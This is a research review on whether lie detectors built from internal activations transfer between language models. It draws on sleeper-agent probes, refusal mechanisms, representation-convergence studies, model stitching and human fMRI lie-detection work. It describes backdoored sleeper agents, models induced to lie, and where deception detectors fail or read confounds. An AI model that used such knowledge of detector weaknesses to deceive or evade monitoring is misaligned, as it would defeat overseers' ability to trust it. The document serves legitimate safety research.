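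MacDiarmid and colleagues needed only two short texts to fit a probe. They asked "Are you a helpful AI?", recorded the activation after the answer "no" and after the answer "yes", and subtracted one from the other. Projecting new prompts onto that direction gave an AUROC of 0.993. The same method worked on sleeper agents built from several base models, but they tested each direction only on the model they had fitted it to.

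According to Tsatsos, a fitted direction carried over well between sleeper agents that had different hidden goals but the same base model, but it did not carry over between base models. The coordinate argument predicts this pattern, because fine-tunes of one base model start with the same axes. Refitting the probe with the same pair of texts worked in each model, which suggests that models with different bases held comparable information.

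The 0.993 is weaker evidence for that inference than it appears, because the signal was so prominent that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. If the two classes formed spherical clouds in 4,096 dimensions, with means three standard deviations apart (d′ = 3), the best of 1,000 should reach only about 0.54. In some middle layers, the largest source of variation in the activations was whether a coding prompt triggered the bad behavior. Almost any related question could therefore yield a working probe, and questions with an obvious true answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987.

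MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that the training used to insert the hidden behavior may have made the direction this prominent. When they applied the same method to Claude 2 without that training, the direction did not separate the prompts. Probes may also transfer between fine-tunes partly because the behavior was inserted the same way in each, and not only because the fine-tunes share axes. A model that came to deceive without anyone inserting the behavior might have a less prominent signal, and nobody knows whether a probe for it would transfer even between fine-tunes.

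### Different coordinates and different content

If two models differ only in coordinates, some map turns one model's activations into the other's. If that map is a rotation Q, the translated probe Qw works as well as the original. A researcher can estimate the map by running both models on the same ordinary texts, without any examples of the new model lying, so a difference in coordinates alone doesn't require a separate lie detector.

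If the models differ in content, a probe transferred with a good map would still detect the wrong thing. One model might lie by recalling the true answer and then suppressing it, while another might take on the role of someone who believes the falsehood and answer from that viewpoint. Both would produce the same false sentence, but a probe that detects the suppression would miss the second model's lies, because that model has nothing to suppress. Speer and colleagues found a similar contrast between frequent cheaters and mostly honest people, and no alignment of their brains would remove it.

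No one has shown that two language models lie in such different ways. The best evidence for the content argument concerns refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, took three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) and taught each to refuse harmful requests in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses.
- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe.
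- ORPO, a form of preference optimization, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

In each model, the researchers found the refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. All three methods turned this direction away from the base model's and from one another's. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO stayed closer to each other than either did to the reasoning-augmented version's. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine between the supervised and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.72 would still give an AUROC of 0.94 when d′ = 3, so a turn of this size is a weak argument for separate detectors. The exact cosines also deserve some caution, because a few coordinates with very large values can dominate them unless researchers first rescale each coordinate, as Tsatsos did.

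The more relevant finding is about which parts of the network produce the refusal. Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching, which works as follows. Run the model on a harmful prompt and on a harmless one. Then repeat the harmful run, but replace the output of one component with its output from the harmless run. Let L be the model's preference for a refusing first word over a complying one. The effect of the component is

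Δ = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful)

A value of 1 means replacing this component alone removes the refusal, and 0 means replacing it makes no difference. A negative value means the component had been suppressing refusal.

In Llama, the components with the largest effects depended on the training method. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest effect (−0.33) came from a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After reasoning-augmented training, the largest effect (+0.90) came from an MLP, a component that processes each token separately. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, many components contributed about equally after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, but very unequally after reasoning-augmented training. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods. The results therefore depended on both the training method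 and the base model.

The models also behaved differently. The supervised Llama model gave harmful answers to role-play prompts 65% of the time, and the reasoning-augmented one did so roughly 10–17% of the time. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the training method, because ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other methods used 20,000. The ranking of Gemma's components was also unstable when Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, except after reasoning-augmented training.

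For a probe, however, it may not matter which component produces a behavior. The residual stream is a sum, and a probe reads only the total. If an attention head in one model and an MLP in another add the same vector to the stream, the probe gives both the same score. A different mechanism breaks the probe only if it changes the activations at the layer the probe reads. Nguyen and colleagues showed that training can change how a behavior arises, but they did not move a probe between their models, so they have not shown that a detector would fail as a result.

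Whether a detector transfers between models may depend on which layer it reads. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that early layers recognize harm using concepts from pre-training, while later layers carry out the refusal. If deception has a similar structure, a probe that reads what a model represents as true might survive a change of training method better than one that reads the processing that leads it to say something else. This is speculation by analogy, but it would explain how the content argument could be right for some detectors and wrong for others.

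The fail-closed training method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly finds a model's refusal directions, disables them, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Each round has to produce a new refusal mechanism that works without the earlier ones. A single model can then have several mechanisms for the same behavior, and a detector fitted to one could miss the others. If lying also has several mechanisms, even a separate detector for each model might not be enough.

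Bakker and Louizos report what looks like a difference in content, although it concerns mathematics rather than lying. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a solution would be correct scored only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B after conversion to shared coordinates, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 0.79. The information was therefore present in the model, but the rule learned from other models did not detect it. The conversion could also have been at fault.

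### What the view predicts and what would refute it

If the coordinate argument is right, a frozen probe that reads native coordinates will perform at chance on an unrelated model, even one of the same size, and much better between fine-tunes of one base model. The evidence so far fits this, though it comes from probes for correctness, harmfulness and planted misbehavior rather than lying. The argument would be refuted if native probes worked consistently across many pairs of independently trained models, with the same sign each time, but that seems unlikely. The argument matters little in practice, however, if a map fitted on ordinary text can easily restore the probe's performance.

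A riskier prediction follows from the content argument: even after the best available translation, a probe from one model should detect another model's lies clearly less well than a probe trained on that second model's own lies. The gap should also be larger when the two models were trained differently. To refute this convincingly, researchers would have to translate a probe fitted to one model's lies without using any labelled lies from the new model, and show that it detects lies as well as the new model's own probe at a low false-positive rate. The result would have to hold across several unrelated model families and beat a text-only baseline, since two models can also word their lies similarly.

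A failed transfer is harder to interpret. It supports the content argument only if two other tests succeed. A probe trained on the new model must work, which shows that the new model's activations contain the information. The same translation must also work for other properties, which shows that the translation is sound.

Supporters of separate detectors can reply that this effort is unnecessary because probes are easy to train. A few hundred labelled examples are often enough, and Cooney and colleagues got good results on prompted lies by using the same recipe to train probes on many models. For deception, though, the labels are the difficult part. A detector for a new model needs examples of that model lying, and researchers usually get them by telling it to lie. If the lies that matter arise in some other way, the detector still has to transfer from instructed lies to real ones, even within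 a single model.

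## The case that models share enough structure for one detector

If models share enough internal structure, a lie detector trained on one could keep working on another, and researchers would not need labelled lies from every new model. One serious argument that they do is that two models can number the axes of their internal representations differently and still both represent one text as closer in meaning to a second than to a third. A detector that used only these relations between texts would not depend on how the axes are numbered.

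### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known version of the argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in design, purpose and kind of training data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. They compare photographs and sentences to these shadows, and suggest that networks that learn from enough of either come to represent the world that produced them.

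Huh and colleagues compare two networks without shared axes by checking whether they place the same inputs near each other. For each input, they list the k other inputs nearest to it in each network. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all inputs. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks also had more neighbours in common with each other. The researchers then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

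Huh and colleagues offer several reasons for this. Every extra task rules out some ways of representing the data, so a network that can do many tasks has fewer options left. Larger networks are more likely to find the best remaining option, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealized world in which every event has exactly one image and one caption. Suppose a network learns to judge whether two observations a and b occurred close together. At the optimum, its activations f(a) and f(b) satisfy

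f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the chance that a and b occur together, P(a) and P(b) are their separate chances, and c is a constant. An image network and a caption network face the same probabilities, so they learn the same inner products apart from the constant. If we subtract each network's average activation, the two sets can then differ only by a rotation or reflection. That is the case in which the translated probe Qw from the previous section works perfectly. Real captions leave a lot out, however, and language models learn to predict the next token rather than to match pairs, so the derivation is only a reason to look for shared structure.

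### Later tests of the hypothesis

Huh and colleagues measured agreement of at most 0.16 out of 1 between vision and language models. They left open whether the shortfall from 1 reflects noise or major differences. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison with ten neighbours per item and 1,024 image–caption pairs. In that setting, a score of 0.16 means that two models share between one and two of the ten neighbours on average. Unrelated models would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the overlap is small but well above chance.

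Gröger and colleagues found a more serious problem with other measures of similarity. Some of them rise simply because a model has more numbers in each activation. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and recomputed the whole comparison each time. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected version of an observed score s is

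max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA, a popular measure of overall geometry, and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart the items are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

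Studies disagree about whether agreement between vision and language models still rises with ability. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that agreement falls as the set of items grows, and that for recent models it no longer rises with scores on reasoning benchmarks. The two kinds of model agree fairly well about broad classes of things but less well about the ordering within a class. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement continues to rise with ability in newer models if the captions are clean and informative.

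Most of this argument concerns agreement between image models and language models, but a lie detector only has to move between language models, which is an easier case. Herbst and colleagues found much higher agreement between models of the same modality, so a probe is more likely to transfer than a score of 0.16 suggests.

The Platonic hypothesis makes a shared representation of truth more plausible than a shared representation of deception. Under this hypothesis, models become alike because they describe the same world, which includes facts such as whales being mammals. Whether a model is now asserting something it represents as false is a fact about the model, so the hypothesis gives no direct reason for two models to encode it in the same way. Models could still learn a similar concept of lying from the many examples in human writing and apply it to their own statements, but this is an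 extra assumption.

Similar geometry is also weak evidence about what a model represents. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that an activation depends on the input as well as the model, so two models may look alike partly because they were given the same text. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation, and that a stronger version may need a task-based analysis. Applying a frozen probe to another model is a task-based test, provided both models' activations are first put into a common format.

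### Describing a text by its similarity to other texts

One such format is the relative representation, which Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. They choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and run each model on all of them. They then describe any new text by how similar its activation is to the activation of each anchor. With activations e(x) for the text and e(a₁) to e(aₖ) for the anchors, the relative representation is

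r(x) = [cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₖ))]

The cosine of two activations is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Two imaginary models, A and B, have only two numbers per activation. Model B's activations have the same layout as Model A's, but rotated by 90° and twice as large.

| Text | Activation in Model A | Activation in Model B | Cosine with the new text in A | Cosine with the new text in B |
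|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Anchor 3 | (4, 3) | (−6, 8) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| New text | (3, 4) | (−8, 6) | | |

For the third anchor in Model A, the cosine is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. Suppose a probe for Model A adds the two native numbers and flags a lie when the total is positive. The new text totals 7 in Model A and −2 in Model B, so the probe flags it only in Model A. A probe that adds the first two cosines and subtracts 1 gives 0.4 in both models. This second probe would also run on a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, because the code always has one entry per anchor.

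The codes match here because rotating, reflecting or uniformly resizing a model's activations leaves every angle unchanged. Other differences change the angles. If a third model had Model A's layout but with the second number tripled, the new text's code would change from (0.60, 0.80, 0.96) to about (0.24, 0.97, 0.99), although no information would be lost. Adding the same constant to every activation also changes the code. Moschella and colleagues must therefore assume that training differences leave angles roughly unchanged, and they test whether this holds in practice.

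One test compared FastText and Word2Vec, two older systems that assign a list of numbers to each English word and that had learned from different texts. For about 20,000 words, the average cosine between a word's two original lists was 0.01. After the lists were rewritten in terms of 300 shared anchor words, the average was 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other system was usually the same word.

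### Moving probes between language models

FastText and Word2Vec encode what words mean. Bakker and Louizos asked whether the same method also works for what a model is about to do, or how well it is doing. Their version proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 300 anchor texts from the training set, or 600 for the safety task.
2. Run the model on each anchor and record the residual stream at the end of the prompt in every layer. Join the layers into one long list. For Llama-3.1-8B it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.
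3. Build the same kind of list for the answer under examination.
4. Compute the angle between that list and each anchor's list, which is the arccosine of their cosine. The answer now has a code of 300 or 600 angles.
5. Train a linear probe on these codes with labelled examples from one model, the source, and freeze it.
6. Run a second model, the target, on the same anchors and compute its codes in the same way. Apply the frozen probe to them.

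The method uses no labels from the target model and fits nothing to it. Joining all the layers removes the need to match layers between models of different depths. Bakker and Louizos also tried single layers, which were not consistently better.

The trivia and safety tasks used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. The mathematics task used four models, because several of the six solved too few problems. Each model was the target in turn, with the others as sources. "Direct transfer" is the average over all the source probes. "Calibrated transfer" uses the source probe that did best on the other source models, so choosing it still requires no labels from the target.

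Bakker and Louizos then measured how much of the performance above chance survived the move:

share kept = (AUROC after transfer − 0.5) / (AUROC on the probe's own model − 0.5)

| Property the probe predicts | Own model | Direct transfer | Calibrated transfer | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which trivia option the model will choose | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 99.1% |
| Which trivia option is correct | 0.937 | 0.887 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
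| Whether Llama Guard 3 labels the reply unsafe | 0.912 | 0.814 | 0.850 | 85.0% |
| Whether a mathematical solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

These results are much better than one would expect from the coordinate argument alone. In mathematics, a borrowed anchored probe matched the 0.779 scored by a standard probe trained on the target model's own activations. The probe made its prediction after the model had written only 128 tokens of its solution. Trivia results hardly changed between 100 and 400 anchors, except on one dataset where fewer anchors worked slightly better.

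Bakker and Louizos also tested directly whether language models arrange the anchors alike. They hid which anchor was which in one of two models and tried to match them up using only the distances between anchors. Their procedure identified 20.7% of the 600 anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. The share ranged from 46.8% for models of the same family on one dataset to 5.3% for models of different families on the same dataset. Probes that used the recovered matching had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.832 with the true matching. A probe on anchored codes needs distances to be similar across models, which is more than Gröger and colleagues found between vision and language models. Still, distances in two language models are evidently similar enough for several tasks.

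None of these tasks involved detecting deception. The two closest tasks concern correctness, but a model can be wrong without lying. The safety labels are even further from deception, because Llama Guard assigns them from the text of the prompt and reply. A probe could therefore predict them in any model that represents the content of that text, whatever the model's intentions. However, *Rift* (2026) applies 48-anchor codes to instructed lies and reports transfer across model families (see the next section).

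### Where the transferred probes failed

The clearest failure in the trivia results was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With two options per question, calibrated transfer scored 0.731 for the correct option, compared with 0.891 for probes tested on the models they were trained on. Most of the loss came from one target, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on it, no better than guessing, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself still did well.

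Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate model on these questions, at 55.8%. Across all 36 combinations of target and trivia dataset, the target's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.976 with how well other models' probes worked on it. Bakker and Louizos take this as a sign that transfer may be less reliable for weak models. Another possible explanation is that some probes learned to detect the option the model will choose instead of the correct option. These two labels are almost the same when the source model answers nearly everything correctly, and the six models averaged 95.8% on the science questions of SciQ. Probes for the model's choice transfer almost perfectly, according to the first row of the table. Such a probe would appear to predict the truth in any target that usually answers correctly, and would fail on a target that is right only 55.8% of the time.

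If this explanation is right, it is a problem for lie detection, because a lie detector has to distinguish what a model says from what it represents as true. Most of the successful trivia transfers come from models in which the two match, and the probes failed where they differed. Scoring the transferred probes only on questions that the target model gets wrong could settle whether the explanation is right.

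The other clear failure was on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that belonged to neither pool. Probes transferred from other models were near chance at identifying correct mathematical solutions on it, although its own probe worked. Transferred trivia probes worked very well on the same model, averaging 0.944 for the correct option. A model can therefore be compatible with other models on one property but not another. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. This design may have contributed to the failure, but Bakker and Louizos could not separate its effect from that of other differences in design and training.

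Transfer depends on the source model as well as the target. On BeaverTails, one of the two sets of safety prompts, a probe trained on Mistral-7B scored 0.429 on Llama-3.1-8B, while the reverse transfer scored 0.829. Transfer between models of different sizes can also work much better in one direction. A probe for correct answers to exam-style questions, trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, nearly matching the large model's own probe at 0.960. The reverse transfer scored only 0.505. Conveniently, the direction that works would let researchers collect labels on the small model, which takes less compute. But the small model was again a poor target, since even its own probe reached only 0.682.

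The averages also look less reassuring at a fixed false-positive rate. With the threshold set to flag 10% of safe replies, probes on their own models caught 82.0% of unsafe replies on BeaverTails, while calibrated transfer caught 63.5%. On Toxic-chat, which contains real conversations with users, the figures were 65.9% and 53.0%. Setting that threshold for a new model would require a collection of its safe replies, so avoiding labels altogether is harder in use than in an AUROC calculation, which needs no threshold.

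Geometric similarity between models, the kind the Platonic debate is about, did not reliably predict how well safety probes transferred in tests by Bakker and Louizos. They measured how closely two models agreed on the distances between anchors. The rank correlation between that agreement and the transferred probes' AUROC was 0.146, with a 95% interval from −0.055 to 0.256. Other similarity measures, including linear CKA, were not reliable either. Two models can therefore be similar overall and still differ in the particular respect that a probe depends on.

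### Fitting a map between two models

Instead of describing both models in a third format, researchers can fit a coordinate map that translates one model's activations into the other's. Suppose a probe with weights w and constant b works on model A, and that a matrix M and a list of constants c turn activations from model B into approximate activations of model A:

x_A ≈ M x_B + c

Substituting this into the probe's formula gives

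w·(M x_B + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·x_B + (w·c + b)

so the translated probe for model B has weights Mᵀw and constant w·c + b. Unlike a rotation or a set of cosines, M can undo unequal stretching, and c can undo a shift. The price is the number of quantities to estimate. Between two models with 4,096 numbers per activation, M has nearly 17 million entries.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps by running ordinary text through both models. They trained a map in each direction to minimize the squared error between the translated and actual activations, with a further penalty when translating there and back did not return the original. To test the maps, they ran text through one model up to a middle layer, translated the activations, and finished the computation in the other model. When they translated from Gemma-2-9B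 to the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the error in predicting the next token was 8.3% higher than the smaller model's own. Translating in the opposite direction lost a good deal more, with an error 39% higher than the larger model's own.

Probes transferred better. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight text-classification datasets and applied them to translated activations from Pythia-160M. On average, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model, though they used no labels from it. Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change what it does. Each vector was meant to make Gemma-2-9B reply in a particular language. The vectors tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all, depending on the language.

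All the model pairs came from the same family and were trained on the same data, which is a favourable case for transfer. The results therefore don't show how well a linear map works between models from different companies. The probes also weren't about lying.

A map fitted on ordinary text may also miss the information a lie detector relies on. *PRISM* (2026) fits a linear map from a smaller model to a larger sibling using only harmless inputs. It first reduces each model's activations to the few directions along which those inputs vary most. This makes the estimate more stable when data is limited, but it discards any direction at right angles to those it keeps. If the harmless inputs contain almost no deception, the activations will vary little along the direction that separates lies from honest answers, and the map may discard it. Including known lies in the inputs would reduce this risk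 but would mean collecting them again.

*Activation space interventions can be transferred between large language models* (Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) also requires fitting something to each new model. It learns a separate mapping between activations for every pair of models, to transfer interventions such as steering vectors. An intervention can succeed if it changes a model's behavior roughly as intended, but a detector must also avoid responding to everything else that varies along the same direction in the activations. Successful steering is therefore only indirect evidence that a detector would transfer.

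*Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) describes ACT-ViT, the detector that comes closest to a single classifier for many models. It treats a model's activations across all layers and tokens as an image. According to Bakker and Louizos, each language model has its own linear adapter, which feeds a shared network trained on labelled activations from several models. ACT-ViT detects hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements, rather than deception.

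| Method | What researchers fit for a new model | Data they need from it | Property or use tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored probes (Bakker and Louizos) | Nothing | Activations for 300 or 600 anchors, unlabelled | Choice of answer, correctness, harmful replies |
| Model stitching (Chen and colleagues) | A linear map with a constant, for each pair of models | Activations for ordinary text run through both models | Text classification, language of the reply |
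| Transferred interventions (Oozeer and colleagues) | A bridge for each pair of models | Activations from both models for the same inputs | Changing a model's behavior |
| ACT-ViT (Bar-Shalom and colleagues) | A linear adapter for each model | Examples on which to train the adapter, normally labelled | Hallucination |

The first two requirements are more attractive for deception because neither involves catching the new model in a lie. Anchored probes take less work and have better evidence of working across unrelated model families, but a fitted map can correct a wider range of differences. No one has yet compared them on the same lies and models.

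### Hyperalignment in brains

Neuroscientists faced the same problem more than a decade earlier. Even after they warp brain scans to a standard anatomy, the fine pattern of activity within a region differs from person to person. James Haxby and colleagues proposed a solution, hyperalignment, in *A common, high-dimensional model of the representational space in human ventral temporal cortex* (2011). They scanned people watching the film *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, so that everyone saw the same thing at the same moment.

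Write person i's scans as a table X_i, with a row for each moment of the film and a column for each voxel. Hyperalignment looks for the rotation R_i that makes the rotated table as similar as possible to a common template G:

minimize ‖X_i R_i − G‖²

Researchers build the template by repeatedly aligning and averaging the participants' scans. Once they know R_i, they can apply it to scans of the same person doing something else. Haxby and colleagues trained classifiers on some people's responses to pictures and tested them on another person. After hyperalignment, these classifiers did about as well as ones trained on the tested person's own scans, and clearly better than they did after anatomical alignment alone.

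The film corresponds to the shared texts, and R_i corresponds to the coordinate map. A new person has to watch the film in the scanner, but nobody has to label that person's responses to the pictures. Decoders that turn brain activity into text normally require many hours of scans from each user. In *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2025), Jerry Tang and Alexander Huth trained decoders on other people and used a related form of alignment to transfer them to a new participant. The output was related in meaning to what the participant heard, even when the alignment relied on films without language.

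*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) applies the common template to artificial networks, fitting one transform per model into a single space that vision and language models share. Aligning ten models this way takes ten transforms, instead of the 45 maps needed to connect every pair separately.

Hyperalignment might improve fMRI lie detection if people's lies produce the same signal in slightly different places, rather than opposite signals as in Speer's study. Even then, scans of people watching a film might be a poor basis for aligning the regions that matter for lie detection. They show a lot about how the brain responds to sights and stories, but probably much less about how it behaves when a person is deciding whether to tell the truth.

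### Similar layers do not make a shared detector

Some of the evidence for a universal lie detector actually supports a different claim, that deception develops similarly from layer to layer in many models. The abstract of *Interpretability of LLM Deception* describes 20 chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that researchers induced to lie knowingly. In every family, the activations passed through the same three stages across the layers. How far a model progressed through the third stage predicted whether it was capable of deception. A few layers and attention heads, all in that stage, caused the lies, and steering reduced lying effectively only when applied to those layers.

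This is a more direct study of deception than any of the transfer experiments above, and it counts somewhat against the idea that each model lies in its own way. But two models can go through the same stages without sharing a direction. In the rotated model from the previous section, new probes trained at each layer would separate lies from honest answers exactly as well as they did before the rotation, so a graph of performance by layer would look identical even though the old frozen probe fails. Anchored codes or a fitted map could repair that mismatch, but we couldn't learn this from the matching graphs. Two models could also have matching graphs because they encode different things that become easy to separate at the same depth.

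Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found nearly identical probe AUROCs across models whose activations had quite different geometry. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible but incorrect answers, and then trained separate probes for each pair to tell the copies' activations apart. Four of the five pairs were perfectly separable by the third layer. However, the Llama and Qwen activations varied mostly along a single direction, while the Gemma activations varied along dozens of directions or more.

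Zolfaghari says this is not strategic deception, because nothing shows that the models trained on wrong answers still represented the right ones. It is also unclear what the probes learned. Probes could detect fine-tuning itself almost perfectly from the first layer, whatever the training answers contained, although further checks suggested that this signal was largely separate from the honesty signal. Rewording the questions reduced AUROC to near chance even within one model, which makes the direction a poor candidate for a detector that has to work across many.

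The claim about layers can be useful even if no single detector works everywhere. If deception reliably appears at a similar relative depth, someone training a separate probe for a new model will know which layers to try first and can use scarce labelled lies to fit the probe instead of searching for a layer.

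## The case that transferred detectors read something other than deception

Researchers who test a detector on a new person or model usually keep the task the same, so a new person plays the same game as the people in the training set and a new model answers the same prompts as the original model. If something in the task regularly accompanies lying, such as a chance to gain money or an instruction to play a character, the original and new subjects will both respond to it. A detector that has learned this response will transfer well even if it has learned nothing about deception. A good transfer score is therefore hard to interpret until someone tests the effect of lying separately from whatever accompanied it.

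### Lies and selfish choices in the same game

The clearest evidence comes from brain scans. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, designed two games with the same players and payoffs, only one of which gave people a chance to lie. They scanned 40 young adults and analysed data from 33, excluding seven who made nearly the same choice throughout at least one game.

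On each trial, the participant saw two ways of splitting money with another player. For example, one option might pay the participant $10 and the other player $7, while the second did the reverse. The other player had to choose an option based only on the participant's message, without seeing the amounts. In the deception game, the participant chose between two statements such as "Option A will earn you more money than B", one true and one false. In the control game, the messages were preferences, such as "I prefer that you choose option A". A selfish message in the control game could cost the other player money, but it made no false claim about the payoffs. Participants decided for themselves when to lie, which makes these lies more natural than those in the card and ring tasks. They recommended the option that favoured themselves in 61.9% of control trials and 54.6% of deception trials,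 so having to lie apparently deterred some of them.

Lee and colleagues ran a leave-one-person-out test on the deception game, averaging each person's lies into one image and honest choices into another. Their classifier labelled 78.8% of these images correctly, but its AUROC on single choices was only 0.566.

The gap between those two figures is about what averaging would produce. By the formula used earlier for rotated probes, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), an AUROC of 0.566 means that lies and honest choices differ by about 0.23 standard deviations. Each person made 40 choices, so roughly 20 went into each average. If the noise in different choices is independent, averaging 20 of them multiplies d′ by √20, and the average lie should score higher than the average honest choice with probability

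Φ(0.23 × √20 / √2) ≈ 0.77

To do well, the classifier needed about 20 lies and 20 honest choices that someone had already sorted into two groups, which an examiner checking a single statement would not have.

Lee and colleagues next applied the same classifier, without retraining, to the control game. It separated selfish choices from generous ones almost as well as it had separated lies from honest messages, with 69.7% accuracy on averaged images and an AUROC of 0.554 on single choices. Neither drop was statistically significant. A comparison among 33 people could miss a real difference, but in a more direct test that mixed lies from one game with selfish choices from the other, the classifier could not tell them apart better than chance.

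The classifier transferred to people outside its training data, but much of what it detected seems to have been a response that accompanies selfish choices, whether or not the person is lying. That response might reflect the selfish motive itself, thoughts about what the other player believes, or unease at breaking a social norm. An ordinary leave-one-person-out test could not have revealed this, because every lie in the deception game was also a selfish choice.

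### Dual-goal tuning

A classifier that responds to selfishness can still contain some signal specific to lying. Lee and colleagues developed dual-goal tuning to keep that signal and remove the response to selfishness. The classifier has to predict lies while performing at chance on the control game.

Let b be the list of weights that the classifier learned from the deception game. Let X₂ be the brain images from the control game, with one row per choice and one column per voxel, and let Y₂ record whether each choice was selfish. Subtract the average from both. Then C = X₂ᵀY₂ measures how strongly each voxel varies with selfishness, and the covariance between the classifier's scores and selfish choices is (b·C)/n, where n is the number of choices. The method subtracts a multiple of C from the weights:

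b′ = b − λ (b·C / C·C) C

Taking the inner product of both sides with C gives b′·C = (1 − λ)(b·C), so setting λ to 1 removes the covariance completely in the data used to compute C. That setting might remove too little or too much in a new person, so the researchers tuned λ to bring the correlation to zero in people left out of training.

After tuning, the correlation between the classifier's scores and selfish choices fell from 0.084 to −0.007, while its AUROC for lies hardly changed, from 0.566 to 0.560. It could now distinguish lies from selfish choices, though barely, with an AUROC of 0.533. Three simpler methods failed to separate the two. One deleted the voxels that responded most to selfishness, which fails if the same voxels respond to lying. Another added the control trials to the training set as examples of truth, and the third used regression to remove the control-game behavior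 from the deception data.

The left occipital pole, a visual area at the back of the brain, predicted lies before tuning but not afterwards. The superior frontal gyrus, which earlier studies had linked to deception, predicted them both before and after.

An AUROC of 0.533 is far too low for use on individual statements, and it does not prove that the remaining signal is deception. Lee and colleagues point out that only the deception game gave participants a message they could evaluate as true or false, so the classifier might detect that evaluation. The method removes only the confounds for which researchers have built a control task. Still, the same subtraction would work on any linear probe, with activations in place of voxels, and it shows that a detector that responds to confounds may be worth repairing.

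### A lie probe that crossed three model families

Most of the cross-model studies described so far tested correctness or harmfulness, but Petr Nyoma's *Rift* tested deception itself. Nyoma collected honest answers and instructed lies about 24 facts from three models of different families: Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). He read activations about two-thirds of the way through each model and put them in a common format using relative representations, with 48 neutral prompts as anchors. He then standardized these representations separately for each model, trained a logistic regression on those from one model, and applied it to the others.

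| What changed between training and test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model family | 0.933 on average (0.87 to 0.98) |
| Lie format | 0.873 on average |
| Model family and lie format | 0.821 on average |
| Model family, between Qwen and SmolLM2, with prompt lengths matched | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Model family, from Qwen to Phi-3, with prompt lengths matched | Near 0 (0.96 before matching) |

The first row is the most direct evidence yet that one lie detector can work on unrelated models. The detector needed no labelled lies from the new model, but standardizing the codes requires a batch of the new model's answers, much as Davatzikos and colleagues needed scans of a new man doing the whole task.

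Nyoma used different prompts to get lies and honest answers. He got lies by telling the model to play a fiction game in which it had to give a wrong answer, and honest answers by just asking the question. All three models could therefore represent the presence of a game, and a probe could learn to detect that instead of deception. He acknowledges this problem in an earlier test on Qwen alone, where a probe trained on lies about geography had an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about science and history.

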